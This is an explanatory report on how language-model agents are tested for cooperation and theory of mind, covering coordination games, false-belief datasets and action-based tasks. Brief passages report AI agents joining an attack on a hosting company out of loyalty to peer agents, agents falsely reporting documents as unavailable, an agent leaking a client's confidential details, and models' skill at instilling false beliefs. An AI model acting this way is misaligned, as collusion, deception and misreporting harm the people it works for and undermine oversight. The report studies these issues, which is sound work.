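# Testing language models as cooperative agents: datasets and protocols for coordination, communication and modelling others

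## What a test of cooperation measures and what it consists of

A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Developers turn the model into an agent by adding code that gives it information about a situation and carries out the actions it writes. These agents increasingly work alongside other agents and people, for instance when they share a software project or negotiate on someone's behalf. A test of cooperation puts one agent, the focal agent, into a situation with one or more others, its co-players, and measures how well it works with them. The co-players may be scripted programs, trained agents, other language models or humans.

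Most benchmarks score a model working alone, and most multi-agent benchmarks score the whole team's result. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) point out that neither score measures whether a particular model is a good teammate, since a model may finish its own part and leave a struggling partner to fail. Among 18 models, they found that those with nearly the same general capability differed by up to 11 points out of 100 as teammates.

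The abilities that help agents cooperate can also do harm. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research in this area, warns that skill at understanding others can also be used to deceive and manipulate them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) lists collusion as a category of risk and gives petrol pricing in Germany as an example. In July 2026, agents built by OpenAI joined an attack on the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wu and colleagues report that METR, an evaluation organisation, traced the agents' participation partly to "a general inclination to help their 'peers'".

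### Cooperative competencies

Cooperative competence is any ability that helps an agent achieve joint gains with others. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) divides it into understanding, communication, commitment and institutions, and illustrates all four with road traffic. Understanding means taking into account what others will do and the beliefs and preferences behind it. For example, a self-driving car has to judge whether a pedestrian looking at a phone has noticed the car. Communication means passing on information that others can interpret, such as a warning to the cars behind about debris on the road. Commitment means making a promise or threat credible. A driver may make room for a car that wants to cross several lanes, but only if that car will not stay in the driver's lane. Institutions are the conventions, norms and formal rules that structure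 behaviour, such as driving on a particular side of the road or paying congestion charges.

This report covers understanding, communication and coordination. Coordination means fitting one's own actions to those of others. Dafoe and colleagues do not list it as a separate competence. It is largely what agents use understanding and communication to achieve.

### Pure coordination and mixed motives

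How hard it is to cooperate depends first on how far the agents want the same thing. In a pure coordination setting, they want exactly the same outcome, like two drivers who meet on an empty road and must each choose a side. In the table below, the first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B keeps left | B keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| A keeps right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

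The drivers' interests don't conflict, but they can still crash because there are two good outcomes, both keeping left or both keeping right, and each driver has to predict which one the other is aiming for. A single message can solve the problem. If driver A announces "left" and driver B understands, B does best to keep left, and then so does A.

In a mixed-motive setting the agents' interests partly conflict. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, here with the payoffs that Dafoe and colleagues give it:

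| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| A defects | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

Whatever B does, A gains 0.5 by defecting, and the same holds for B. If both therefore defect, each gets 0, although both could have had 1 by cooperating. Talk does not help much, since an agent that intends to defect also gains by promising to cooperate. A binding conditional commitment would help, such as "I cooperate if and only if you do."

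In a test of pure coordination, withholding useful information from a partner is a failure because the agent has no good reason to do it, but with mixed motives it may be correct. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) studied agents that work for different people or organisations. They observe that withholding a fact is loyalty in a negotiator but a failure in a compliance agent that is covering something up.

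### Theory of mind and focal points

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and knowledge to others and to predict what they will do. Suppose a colleague saves a file in one folder and goes to lunch, and someone moves the file while she is away. To predict where she will look for it, one has to reason from where she believes the file is rather than where it actually is.

Preferences matter in the same way. In an example from Dafoe and colleagues, two researchers each choose one of two problems to work on. One is happy with either problem as long as they work together, while the other strictly prefers problem C. If the flexible researcher knows this, she chooses C and both get their best outcome. If she doesn't, she may choose the other problem because she fears her colleague will, and both end up worse off. Beliefs about beliefs may matter too, such as whether the colleague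 knows that the flexible researcher knows her preference.

Sometimes no option has a better payoff than the others. For example, two people who cannot talk must each choose one of ten tiles, nine grey and one red, and they win only if they choose the same one. The reward is the same whichever tile they match on, and if they choose at random they will match one time in ten. They can do better by both choosing the red tile, because each can expect the other to notice it and to expect the same in return. Such an option is called a focal point, or Schelling point, after the economist Thomas Schelling.

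### Capability and propensity

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities* distinguishes a system's capabilities (what it can do) from its propensities (what it tends to do). An agent may be able to answer a partner's question but seldom do so. The foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities* lists spite, vengefulness and attachment to a certain idea of fairness as examples of propensities. It also distinguishes cooperativeness from plain altruism. An agent that always cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma is easy to exploit, and few people would want it to act for them.

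A test records behaviour, which depends on both an agent's capabilities and its propensities. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) makes a related distinction between competence, which is having a capability, and performance, which is successfully showing it. Repeated success is therefore reasonable evidence that an agent has an ability, but failure is much weaker evidence that it lacks one. Testers also need to account for propensities because they can have more than a minor effect on results. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports that differences in traits such as risk aversion led to predictable differences in task performance between systems with similar capability profiles.

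### The five parts of a test

A very small test might put two agents, A and B, in front of a locked door with a keypad that takes four digits. A has a note with the first two digits, 41, and B has a note with the last two, 73. They can send each other messages, and either can type. If the door opens within ten turns, each receives one point.

This test, like every test in the field, has five parts. The environment is the set of rules, states, observations and actions, which here means the door, the notes, the keypad and the ten-turn limit. The co-players are whoever joins the focal agent. If A is the focal agent, B might be a copy of A (self-play), a separately made agent (cross-play), a script or a person. A scenario is an environment with a specified set of co-players. The message channel determines who can write to whom, at what length and with what delay.

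The harness is the code around the language model. It builds the model's prompt, keeps its memory and turns its text into actions. It can also cause failures that look like the model's. If the harness drops old messages from the prompt to save space, A may ask for the same two digits again and again. If it accepts only the command "TYPE 4173", an agent that writes "I enter 4173" enters nothing. Finally, the score is the rule that turns a run into a number.

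A tester can find out which part is responsible for a result by changing one part and holding the others fixed. Shekkizhar and colleagues did this with the situation, the communication protocol, the harness and the model, in more than 2,500 runs across 488 situations. They could not fully separate the effect of the harness from that of the model, because they ran each model in a harness that suited it, such as Claude Code for all Anthropic models.

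Researchers describe the environment formally as a partially observable stochastic game. It is "stochastic" because chance may affect what follows from an action, and "partially observable" because each agent sees only part of the situation. *PettingZoo* (2020), which presents a software library for multi-agent reinforcement learning (training several agents by trial and error on rewards), gives the notation:

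⟨S, s₀, N, (Aᵢ), P, (Rᵢ), (Ωᵢ), (Oᵢ)⟩

S is the set of possible states, s₀ is the initial state and N is the number of agents. Aᵢ is the set of actions available to agent i. P gives the probability of each next state once all agents have acted, and Rᵢ determines agent i's reward. Ωᵢ is the set of observations agent i can receive, and Oᵢ gives the probability of each. In the door test, the state includes both halves of the code, but agent A observes only its own half and whatever agent B has sent.

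As *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, an agent in such a game chooses each action based on its own past observations and actions. The environment determines whether it sees what the others did. If every agent has the same reward function, the game is one of pure common interest. The notation has no symbol for the message channel, because a message is an action by one agent that appears in another's observation. It also has no symbol for the harness. The harness sits between the game and the model, so the player is always the model and the harness together.

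### Why the team score is not enough

Now suppose that the ten turns run out and the door is still shut. At least four different things may have gone wrong.

| Cause | What happened | Team score |
|---|---|---|
| A did not ask | A tried guesses at the keypad, although B would have answered a question | 0 |
| B did not answer | A asked for the last two digits and B sent nothing useful | 0 |
| A misjudged what B knew | A assumed that B had the whole code and left the typing to B | 0 |
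| A mistyped the code | A had all four digits and entered 4137 | 0 |

The score is the same in every row because it depends only on whether the door opened. Running the test more times does not reveal why it stayed shut. If the door opens in 60 runs out of 100, the other 40 may all be cases of silence or all typing errors. These causes need different remedies and involve different abilities. Misjudging what B knew is a failure of theory of mind, while a typing error is not a failure of cooperation. If B did not answer, the fault may lie entirely outside the agent under test.

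The same problem appears in larger tests. *MASBench* (2026) is a benchmark in which each agent sees only part of the information. In its sample of 40 failures on reasoning tasks, the most common type was an incomplete answer, with 16 cases. It is impossible to tell from an incomplete answer alone whether the missing information was unavailable, badly exchanged or left out of the final answer.

Automating part of the exchange is one way to separate the causes. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) in effect runs a large version of the door test. Ten copies of one model play 20 rounds. Each agent always has two tasks, every task requires four pieces of information, and other agents hold most of the pieces. A public directory lists who holds what, sending is free, and all agents are instructed to maximise the group's total revenue. A simple program that always asks,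 answers and submits immediately completes about 204 tasks, and the results below are percentages of that number.

GPT-5-mini reached 38.6% and Gemini-2.5-Flash 30.5%, but their weaknesses differed. GPT-5-mini had trouble supplying information, while Gemini-2.5-Flash had trouble asking for it or submitting finished work. Yadav and colleagues showed this by automating requests and answers separately. When the system sent all requests automatically, so that the agents only had to answer and submit, GPT-5-mini fell to 18.6% and Gemini-2.5-Flash rose to 86.4%. When the system instead answered every request automatically, GPT-5-mini reached 95.3% and Gemini-2.5-Flash only 25.6%. A small bonus for each truthful answer improved the results of models that had withheld information, which suggests that they had the capability to share it but lacked the propensity.

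The results of this method can be hard to interpret, however. In the ordinary condition, o3-mini answered 94.6% of requests and reached 50.4%. With automatic requests it reached only 17.2%, which is odd for a model that already answered nearly every request. The larger number of requests may have overwhelmed the model or its harness, in which case the drop is not good evidence of unwillingness to share.

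Another approach is to rule out lack of ability first. Wu and colleagues run each task in three versions: the model alone with all the facts, the model in a team where nothing goes wrong, and the model in a team where a scripted teammate creates a problem. They score a model only on the tasks it solves alone. In the door test, this would exclude an agent that cannot type four digits correctly even when it has them all. Grok 4.7 solved 220 of the 240 tasks alone. But it passed only 24% of the tests where a teammate held the decisive fact without realising that it mattered, against 94% for Gemini 4 Argon. Grok 4.7's result is close to the first row of the table, the agent that does not ask.

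A tester can also read the logs. Shekkizhar and colleagues compared agents' claims with their computers' records and derived 20 types of failure. Some leading agents reported a document as "not provided" without contacting anyone, although a colleague had it. Others misjudged what their peers had and asked them to analyse files that only the requester had. Whether an agent asked depended mostly on whether the task's wording named the peer with the missing document, so a failure to ask may reflect the prompt as much as the model. The list of four causes is also incomplete. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorts 456 records of failed communication and finds poor sharing of information in only 29, whereas in 98 the agents had interpreted the task or its terms differently. In the door example, A and B might exchange their digits correctly and then each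 wait for the other to type.

A good team score can be just as misleading. In one negotiation run by Shekkizhar and colleagues, a client's agent and a vendor's agent filed matching settlements of $24,000 for a breach of a service contract, and the result passed all ten outcome checks. But the vendor's agent had disclosed confidential details about the cause of the breach, and it scored 4 out of 10 for conduct. Where interests conflict, each agent therefore needs its own score, based on how well it follows the instructions of the party it works for.

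## Question-and-answer datasets for reasoning about other minds

In one failed run of the door test, agent A assumed that B had the whole code. A tester can look for this kind of mistake without having agents interact, by giving a language model a short story in which the characters know different things and asking what one of them believes or will do. The tester then compares the answer with a key. Most tests of theory of mind in language models take this form, which psychologists first developed for children.

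### How a false-belief item works

The best-known item is the Sally-Anne test. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. When Sally comes back, the child being tested has to say where she will look for it. The right answer is the basket because Sally did not see the move. A child who answers "the box" has used their own knowledge instead of Sally's.

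*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) adopts two conditions for a valid item from earlier work in psychology. The character's mental state must differ from the test-taker's own, and answering correctly should require reasoning about minds rather than something simpler. The first condition is easy to satisfy, and most disputes about these datasets concern the second.

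A question about what Sally believes is first-order. A second-order question asks what one character believes about another's belief. Suppose Bob puts an apple in a basket while Ann watches, then leaves. Ann moves the apple to a drawer. Bob sees her do it through the window, but she does not notice him.

| Event | Where the apple is | Where Bob thinks it is | Where Ann thinks Bob thinks it is |
|---|---|---|---|
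| Bob puts it in the basket | basket | basket | basket |
| Bob goes out | basket | basket | basket |
| Ann moves it and Bob secretly watches | drawer | drawer | basket |

The answer to "Where will Bob look?" is "the drawer", and the answer to "Where does Ann think Bob will look?" is "the basket". Without the window, both answers would be "the basket", and a model could get the second-order question right by working out only what Bob believes.

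The simplest score is the share of answers that match the key. When the answer is one of two containers, guessing gives 50%. De Haan and colleagues also mark the reasoning. They give two points for a right answer with a correct explanation, one if the model comes close or corrects itself when asked why, and none if the reasoning is wrong. On some datasets, a model gets credit only if it correctly answers every question of a given type about a story, which lowers scores considerably. For example, a model that has a 90% chance of being right on each of five independent questions gets all five right only 59% of the time.

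### From ToMi to SimpleToM

ToMi (2019) used a program to write the stories, which made it possible to test models on thousands of such items. Characters could only enter a room, leave it or move an object to another container. Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Explore Theory-of-Mind* that the program also picked objects and containers independently, which often led to odd combinations. Hi-ToM (2023) extended the format to higher orders of belief, such as what Ann thinks Bob thinks Carol thinks. It also introduced deception, according to *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026). Characters in Hi-ToM can tell each other things, but only as the last action in a story.

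*FANToM* (2023) uses conversations instead of stories about moved objects. Some characters miss part of what the others say, and the model has to keep track of who knows what. Like some other datasets, it requires a model to answer all questions of a type correctly. Its texts can exceed 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), so a low score may also reflect trouble with long texts.

OpenToM (2024) used language models to generate its stories. In *SimpleToM*, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) object that these stories, like those of ToMi and Hi-ToM, are still about moved objects. They also object that phrases in OpenToM such as "unknown to Amy" show the model which facts about the characters' minds will matter.

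Gu and colleagues' own dataset avoids such phrases and has questions about actions as well as beliefs. Each story has two sentences. In one story, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model must say whether Mary is aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the chips or report the mould, and, given that she paid, whether that was reasonable. The stories cover ten kinds of everyday situation, including second-hand sales, locked phones and closed bags. Language models wrote 3,600 stories, and Gu and colleagues kept the 1,147 that three human annotators all found valid in every respect.

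GPT-5 answered 98.5% of the awareness questions correctly, but only 64.4% of the questions about what the character would do and 40.0% of those about whether the character's behaviour was reasonable. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%. GPT-5 apparently tended to judge Mary by what the reader knows. The word "reasonable" may partly explain the lowest score, because paying for mouldy chips is a poor decision given the facts. But it cannot explain the drop on the questions about what the character would do, and Gu and colleagues report that humans were more consistent across the three types of question.

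In an experiment with three older models, Gu and colleagues put each model's own answer about awareness back into the prompt. This raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 67.0% to 96.9% on predicting behaviour and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judging it. GPT-4o also improved, but still judged only 42.2% of cases correctly. A general instruction to think step by step helped less. In one case, GPT-4o, given this instruction, reasoned that a neighbour would avoid a toolbox because a snake was hidden in it, although the neighbour had no way of knowing that.

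### How ExploreToM generates hard stories

A fixed set of stories becomes less useful once models can solve it or have seen it in training. Sclar and colleagues built ExploreToM, which instead searches in five steps for new stories that a particular model gets wrong.

1. A language model proposes a setting with characters, rooms, objects, containers and topics of conversation. It proposes them all together so that they fit each other. It also suggests changes to the objects, such as salting an apple.
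2. A program builds a story from a list of permitted actions, such as entering a room, moving an object or telling someone about a change. Each action has hand-written rules for when it is possible and how it changes the facts and each character's beliefs. A character may also watch in secret, like Bob at the window, or miss an event because of a distraction.
3. The program writes questions about the facts and about first- and second-order beliefs. It takes the answers from its own record of the story, without using a language model.
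4. The model under test answers the questions, and the program continues with the most promising partial stories, adding a few actions at a time.
5. A language model can then turn the list of actions into prose, one action at a time. After each one, a language model checks that the characters' beliefs are still the same.

The fourth step uses A* search, a standard method for finding a low-cost path through a large number of possibilities. Each partial story s receives the value

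f(s) = g(s) + h(s), where h(s) = α(1 − p).

Here g(s) is the share of questions the model answers correctly, and p is the share of randomly sampled continuations that would meet the tester's requirements, such as having exactly three people in the story. The program gives priority to low values. Sclar and colleagues set α to 0.1 and sampled 50 continuations. If the model answers 30% of the questions about a story correctly and 10 of the 50 continuations meet the requirements, the value is 0.30 + 0.08 = 0.38. Another story, with 40% correct answers and all 50 continuations suitable, has a value of 0.40. The program therefore ranks the first story higher, even though most of its continuations are unsuitable.

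Human answers to 100 questions matched the answer key 99% of the time. Agreement fell to 89% for stories in prose, so Sclar and colleagues test models on the bare lists of actions and use the prose only for training.

In 2024 GPT-4o scored as low as 9% on some sets of these stories, and Llama 3.1 70B as low as 0%. Both models are now old, and the scores don't measure how often they fail on ordinary stories, because the search selected stories that they failed. The sets were also difficult for other models. In a larger sample, GPT-4o answered 61% of the questions correctly on stories aimed at it and 68% on stories aimed at Llama.

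Many of the errors also had little to do with other minds. Sclar and colleagues separated questions that every character would answer the same way from questions on which the characters would differ. Questions of the first kind require only keeping track of the facts, yet GPT-4o answered 37% of them correctly, compared with 58% of the second kind. Its total score therefore partly reflects poor tracking of facts, not just poor theory of mind.

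### Altered stories and shortcuts

Early successes on false-belief items led some researchers to suggest that theory of mind had emerged in language models on its own. Ullman (2023) tested this by changing familiar stories in ways that seem trivial to a human reader but alter the right answer. GPT-3 had passed the original items but failed the new ones, and Ullman concluded that it had not really grasped the principle behind them.

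Newer models may have been trained on Ullman's paper, so de Haan and colleagues wrote new stories based on the same kinds of change, two for each of seven changes. In one, Jake puts toys in a shoebox, labels it "nike shoes" himself and then reads the label. Claude, with its reasoning mode off, answered that Jake believed the box contained Nike shoes, but corrected itself when asked why. Claude earned full marks on ten of the fourteen stories with reasoning on, and 7 of the 10 possible points on those same ten with reasoning off.

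The other four stories involved two of the changes, and only GPT-5 earned any points on them, with two half marks. In one story, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves for school, and Lin moves it to a suitcase. Claude called this a "classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look on the chest. This is wrong according to the answer key, apparently because the flower would be in plain sight when Adu came back. Human readers would have to picture the room to notice this, and a few might not. With only two stories per change, the experiment can show that a weakness exists but not how common it is.

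A related objection is that models may get ordinary items right by using a shortcut. *ToMBench* (2024) calls this the "Clever Hans" phenomenon, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to the body language of the people around it. Shapira and colleagues raised the same worry in 2023, and FANToM lists their work among studies where models fell short of human performance. In the Sally-Anne test, the rule "name the place where the object was first" gives the right answer without any concept of belief. A tester can catch this by adding stories in which Sally stays and watches the move. ParaphrasedToMi, a reworded version of ToMi designed to remove misleading regularities, reports scores on true and false beliefs separately.

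An even simpler shortcut is to ignore what the characters believe and report the facts. Sclar and colleagues randomly generated 1,000 stories using ToMi's three actions. For 91% to 95% of the questions, every character would have given the same answer, and at least 78% of the stories had no question on which the characters would disagree. Dataset designers therefore have to select stories in which the characters' beliefs differ.

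Training can also raise scores, but a large gain on one dataset may not carry over to another that is supposed to measure the same ability. After Sclar and colleagues trained a small Llama model on ExploreToM stories, its score on ToMi rose from 68% to 95%, while its score on FANToM stayed near zero (0.3% before and 0.2% after). They attribute the lack of progress on FANToM to its long texts.

### How models of 2025 and 2026 score

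Recent models do well on the classic items. De Haan and colleagues gave GPT-5, Claude and DeepSeek R1 three first-order and three second-order Sally-Anne-type stories, and all three models got full marks. In an experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), models gave probabilities instead of a single answer, which can show whether knowing the object's true location biases a model's estimate of where the character believes it is. GPT-5 assigned a probability of about 100% to the location that matched the character's belief, while GPT-4o assigned it only 43% in one condition.

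Scores are lower when the question does not mention beliefs. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) adapted 500 stories from two fiction websites for *Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?* In one example, Mark throws a stick for his dog among some trees. The dog stops beside a badly injured person whom Mark cannot see. Mark checks the time and calls the dog. The model must predict whether he will look for the dog or phone for an ambulance. In the Sally-Anne test, an object is moved between two locations, and a model can answer correctly by choosing the earlier one. That shortcut is not available here, so the model has to notice for itself that Mark does not know about the injured person.

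| | Correct next action (guessing gives 50%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning effort) | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 (high reasoning effort) | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69% |
| Humans | 92% |

The human figure is rough because it comes from only two people and 50 questions, but the gap of 23 points is too large to be explained by chance alone. A second task was to say whether a story contained a character acting on knowledge they could not have. The gap on this task was smaller, with Claude Opus 4.5 right 68% of the time and the humans 76%.

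When Yang and colleagues told the models to pay attention to what the characters knew, accuracy on the first task rose by 14.8 points on average, and the best model reached 85%. This result fits better with a gap between capability and propensity, where the models can often make the inference but tend not to make it unprompted, than with Yang and colleagues' view that the models do not understand how people's actions depend on their knowledge. A model that lacked this understanding should gain little from a reminder. Needing one is still a weakness in a teammate, since the situation will seldom provide it.

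It may also explain why the studies disagree about reasoning. De Haan and colleagues found that reasoning made Claude more reliable on altered stories, whereas Yang and colleagues found no clear benefit from longer reasoning. More reasoning probably helps when the question already points to someone's beliefs, and helps less when the model has not identified those beliefs as relevant. Models have also made some progress on questions of this kind. GPT-5 averaged 67.7% across the three parts of SimpleToM, and Yang and colleagues report 77% for GPT-5.4 on the same dataset.

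### Literal and functional theory of mind

These datasets all ask about someone else, but none requires the model to do anything with its answer. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that most theory of mind benchmarks are "broken" for this reason. They argue that we can't assume, as we do with people, that a language model that can predict what a colleague will do will also take the prediction into account when acting. They therefore distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict others, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt to them.

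They measure the literal kind by the distance between a partner's actual and predicted behaviour, which in their experiments is simply the percentage of wrong predictions. For the functional kind they use regret:

Regret = Σₜ (r*ₜ − rₜ)

In round t, rₜ is the agent's reward and r*ₜ is the reward it would have received from the best possible response to this partner.

Their main example is 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against a partner that always makes the same move. A win is worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. If the partner always plays rock, an agent should soon switch to paper and keep winning. Random play averages 0 points per round when the best possible average is 1, so its regret is 1 per round. Llama 2 70B predicted the partner's move correctly 96.8% of the time, yet its regret was 0.971, barely better than random play. If it had always played the best response to its own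 predictions, its regret would have been 0.048.

This is clear evidence that a model can predict a partner's moves and still fail to act well on its predictions. It is less clear that the missing ability is theory of mind. Riemer and colleagues also told a newer model, Llama 3 70B, which move the partner was about to make. Its regret was still 0.238, while a simple program that learned by trial and error had 0.083. An agent that already knows the partner's next move has no need to model the partner, so the remaining errors must have another source. Riemer and colleagues suspect that the model has difficulty reasoning over the long record of earlier rounds. The simple program did well without representing beliefs at all. Riemer and colleagues accept this consequence of their definition, which is based on the problem the ability solves and not on how an agent solves it. But under that definition,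 a low functional score, like a low team score, can have several causes.

A low score on prediction questions also does not prove that an agent will adapt badly. A 32-billion-parameter reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1 had a regret of only 0.074 against partners with a fixed move, although it predicted their moves correctly just 63.7% of the time. Its regret rose to 0.906 when the partner's moves depended on its own. Riemer and colleagues tested only open models, most of them from 2023 and 2024, so their results are weak evidence about current systems, but their distinction between predicting a partner's moves and adapting to them does not depend on those results. Even SimpleToM's questions about behaviour remain on the literal side of that distinction, because they ask what Mary will do and never what the model should do about it.

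"Broken" is too strong, however. Riemer and colleagues themselves grant that literal theory of mind may be enough for a system that only gives people insights and leaves the decisions to them. Question datasets are incomplete tests of an agent that has to act, but unlike tests of interaction, they can isolate a single inference. In the door test, asking agent A "Does B know the first two digits?" would check directly whether A had misjudged what B knew. The question has a known right answer, and no partner's mistakes could affect the result. The format also suits other subjects, such as the coordination games in CoordQA.

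Question sets also cost less to run than long interactions. Large sets can still be expensive to run on reasoning models. De Haan and colleagues dropped a plan to do so because of the expense and environmental impact, and relied on published results instead. Scores on these questions cannot show whether higher scores lead to better teamwork. Riemer and colleagues used the most informative design, in which the same model predicts its partner's move and chooses its own. If the prediction is right but the move is wrong, the fault lies somewhere between the two steps.

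## Tests in which an agent must act on its model of others

A tester can turn the Sally-Anne test into a test of action by giving the language model Anne's part. The marble is in the basket, Sally is in the room, and the model's goal is to get the marble into the box while Sally still believes it is in the basket. The model can move objects and send people in and out of the room. A model that takes into account what Sally can see sends her out before moving the marble, while one that ignores her beliefs moves it at once, in front of her.

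The designer of such a task has to decide what the focal agent sees, what it must infer about the other agent, which action would show that it had inferred correctly, and which action a player with no model of others would take. The two actions must differ. If Sally were already outside, players with and without a model of others would both move the marble and succeed, so success would not be evidence of theory of mind.

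### Bringing about a belief

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) builds 600 tasks of this kind on ExploreToM, the program that tracks the facts and each character's beliefs. Each task has one to three goals, such as making Liam believe that Ava is in the break room when she is somewhere else. Some goals concern beliefs about beliefs. The model can move characters and objects between rooms, put objects into containers, or change an object's state. The characters go wherever the model sends them and otherwise only watch.

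Every task also has a question-and-answer version, which tells a story in which the same goals have been met and asks about each belief and fact in them. A model passes only if it answers every question correctly. The table gives results for the 440 tasks that involve a false belief, calculated from the counts that Slater and colleagues report.

| Model | Answered all questions correctly | Achieved the goals by acting |
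|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.1% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80.9% | 36.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5 | 76.8% | 79.5% |

GPT-5 ranked last of these four on the questions but was by far the best at acting. Two older Claude Haiku models achieved almost none of the goals. GPT-5 was also the only model to do better than a group of 40 people, who had all passed two easy trial tasks. That comparison is rough because the people clicked and dragged on a picture, while the models worked with text.

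Both people and models were better at bringing about true beliefs than false ones. Slater and colleagues take this as a good sign for safety, since an agent that can influence beliefs could use that ability to mislead people. But the difference was much smaller for GPT-5, the most capable model they tested.

### The epistemic Schelling point test

Slater and colleagues' characters always obey, so the model never has to predict what another agent will choose. In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) test this kind of prediction with a game in which two copies of a model must pick the same word without communicating. The right word is a focal point that depends on what each player knows about the other, which Rocca and colleagues call an epistemic Schelling point.

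Two players each receive a profession and the same four words in random order. They win only if they choose the same word. For a tailor and a surgeon, the words are "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle". "Fabric" relates closely to the tailor's work and "scalpel" to the surgeon's, while "stitches" relates less closely to both and "bicycle" to neither.

Rocca and colleagues run the game under three conditions. In the symmetric condition, each player knows the other's profession. In the asymmetric condition, the tailor knows that the other player is a surgeon, but the surgeon knows nothing about the tailor. In the zero-knowledge condition, neither knows the other's profession. In every condition, the prompt tells both players who knows what.

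With symmetric knowledge, the players should choose "stitches", because "fabric" and "scalpel" are equally good candidates. With asymmetric knowledge, the surgeon has no reason to think of fabric, or to look for a word that links two professions. The tailor should realise this and choose "scalpel". With zero knowledge, neither player can expect the other to favour a word from the first player's work, so both should choose "bicycle".

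Success in a single condition is weak evidence of theory of mind, because simpler rules can also produce the expected word. The table below shows three such rules. Each cell gives the tailor's choice, then the surgeon's.

| Rule | Symmetric | Asymmetric | Zero knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the word closest to your own profession | fabric, scalpel | fabric, scalpel | fabric, scalpel |
| Choose the word that best fits every profession in your prompt | stitches, stitches | stitches, scalpel | fabric, scalpel |
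| Choose the odd one out | bicycle, bicycle | bicycle, bicycle | bicycle, bicycle |
| Choose what the other player can expect | stitches, stitches | scalpel, scalpel | bicycle, bicycle |

Only the last rule gives the expected word every time. The test's main control is to keep the words and professions the same while changing what the players know, so a model has to change its choice for the right reason. The tailor's choice in the asymmetric condition is especially informative, because the surgeon can choose correctly there just by picking the word closest to their own work.

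The table also shows a problem with the scoring. Two players match in every game if both always choose the odd one out, or if both always choose the first word in alphabetical order, and in either case they have followed the prompt. Rocca and colleagues call such matches "accidental" and record them separately from matches on the expected word. Their main score therefore measures whether a pair used the information about what the players know, which is not quite the same as whether the pair coordinated.

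They tested 14 models on ten pairs of professions, under three conditions and with three prompts, which makes 90 games per model and 1,260 in total. One prompt asked only for a word, another asked the model to think step by step, and the third asked it to think about what the other player would do given what each knew. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched on the expected word in nearly all symmetric and asymmetric games. The other models were Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and open models with 1 to 31 billion parameters, and they did far worse:

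- In the symmetric condition, most models missed the expected match in more than half of their games.
- In the asymmetric condition, they typically achieved it in 20% to 30%. The usual mistake was that the informed player chose its own word or the shared one.
- In the zero-knowledge condition, most achieved it in 10% to 30% of games with the prompt about the other player's knowledge, and almost never with the other two prompts. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro had trouble without that prompt.

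Two players choosing at random would both pick the expected word in one game out of 16 (about 6%), so most models did better than chance, at least in the first two conditions.

Rocca and colleagues also used Gemini 3.1 Pro to classify the errors in the models' written reasoning. In failed asymmetric games, the models most often misjudged or ignored what the other player knew. In many failed games, a model described both players' knowledge correctly, which Rocca and colleagues interpret as difficulty acting on correct inferences. This interpretation is only partly convincing, because one player's bad choice is enough to make a game fail, and some of the correct reasoning may have come from the player that chose well.

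The study has other limitations. Gemini 3.1 Pro generated the test material and also judged the reasoning, so its high score may partly reflect word associations it shares with the test. Each model played only ten games for each combination of condition and prompt, so one game changes a result by ten percentage points. Two of the ten pairs both feature a tailor and a surgeon, with nearly the same words. No humans played, so nobody knows how many people would choose "bicycle". Rocca and colleagues describe the work as a pilot study, and it included only one frontier model. The study is good evidence that many smaller models fail to use information about a partner's knowledge, but weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

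### Choosing what to reveal

In the word game, an agent can only adapt to what its partner knows. When agents can send messages, they can also change what others know, and they may have to inform one agent without informing another.

*The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) adapts for language models the board game Decrypto, in which a player must give hints that a partner understands but an opponent does not. Alice and her partner, Bob, share four secret keywords, for example "star", "jazz", "thunder" and "plane". Each turn, Alice receives a code such as 2-3-4 and must give one hint for each digit, perhaps "bass", "Zeus" and "takeoff". Bob and the opponent, Eve, both see the hints and guess the code, which then becomes public. If earlier hints for the digit 3 were "lightning" and "Zeus", Eve can guess that another hint about storms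 means 3. Alice and Bob lose if Bob guesses wrong twice or Eve guesses right twice within eight turns. If Alice has no model of Eve, she gives the most obvious hints, which help Bob but soon help Eve as well.

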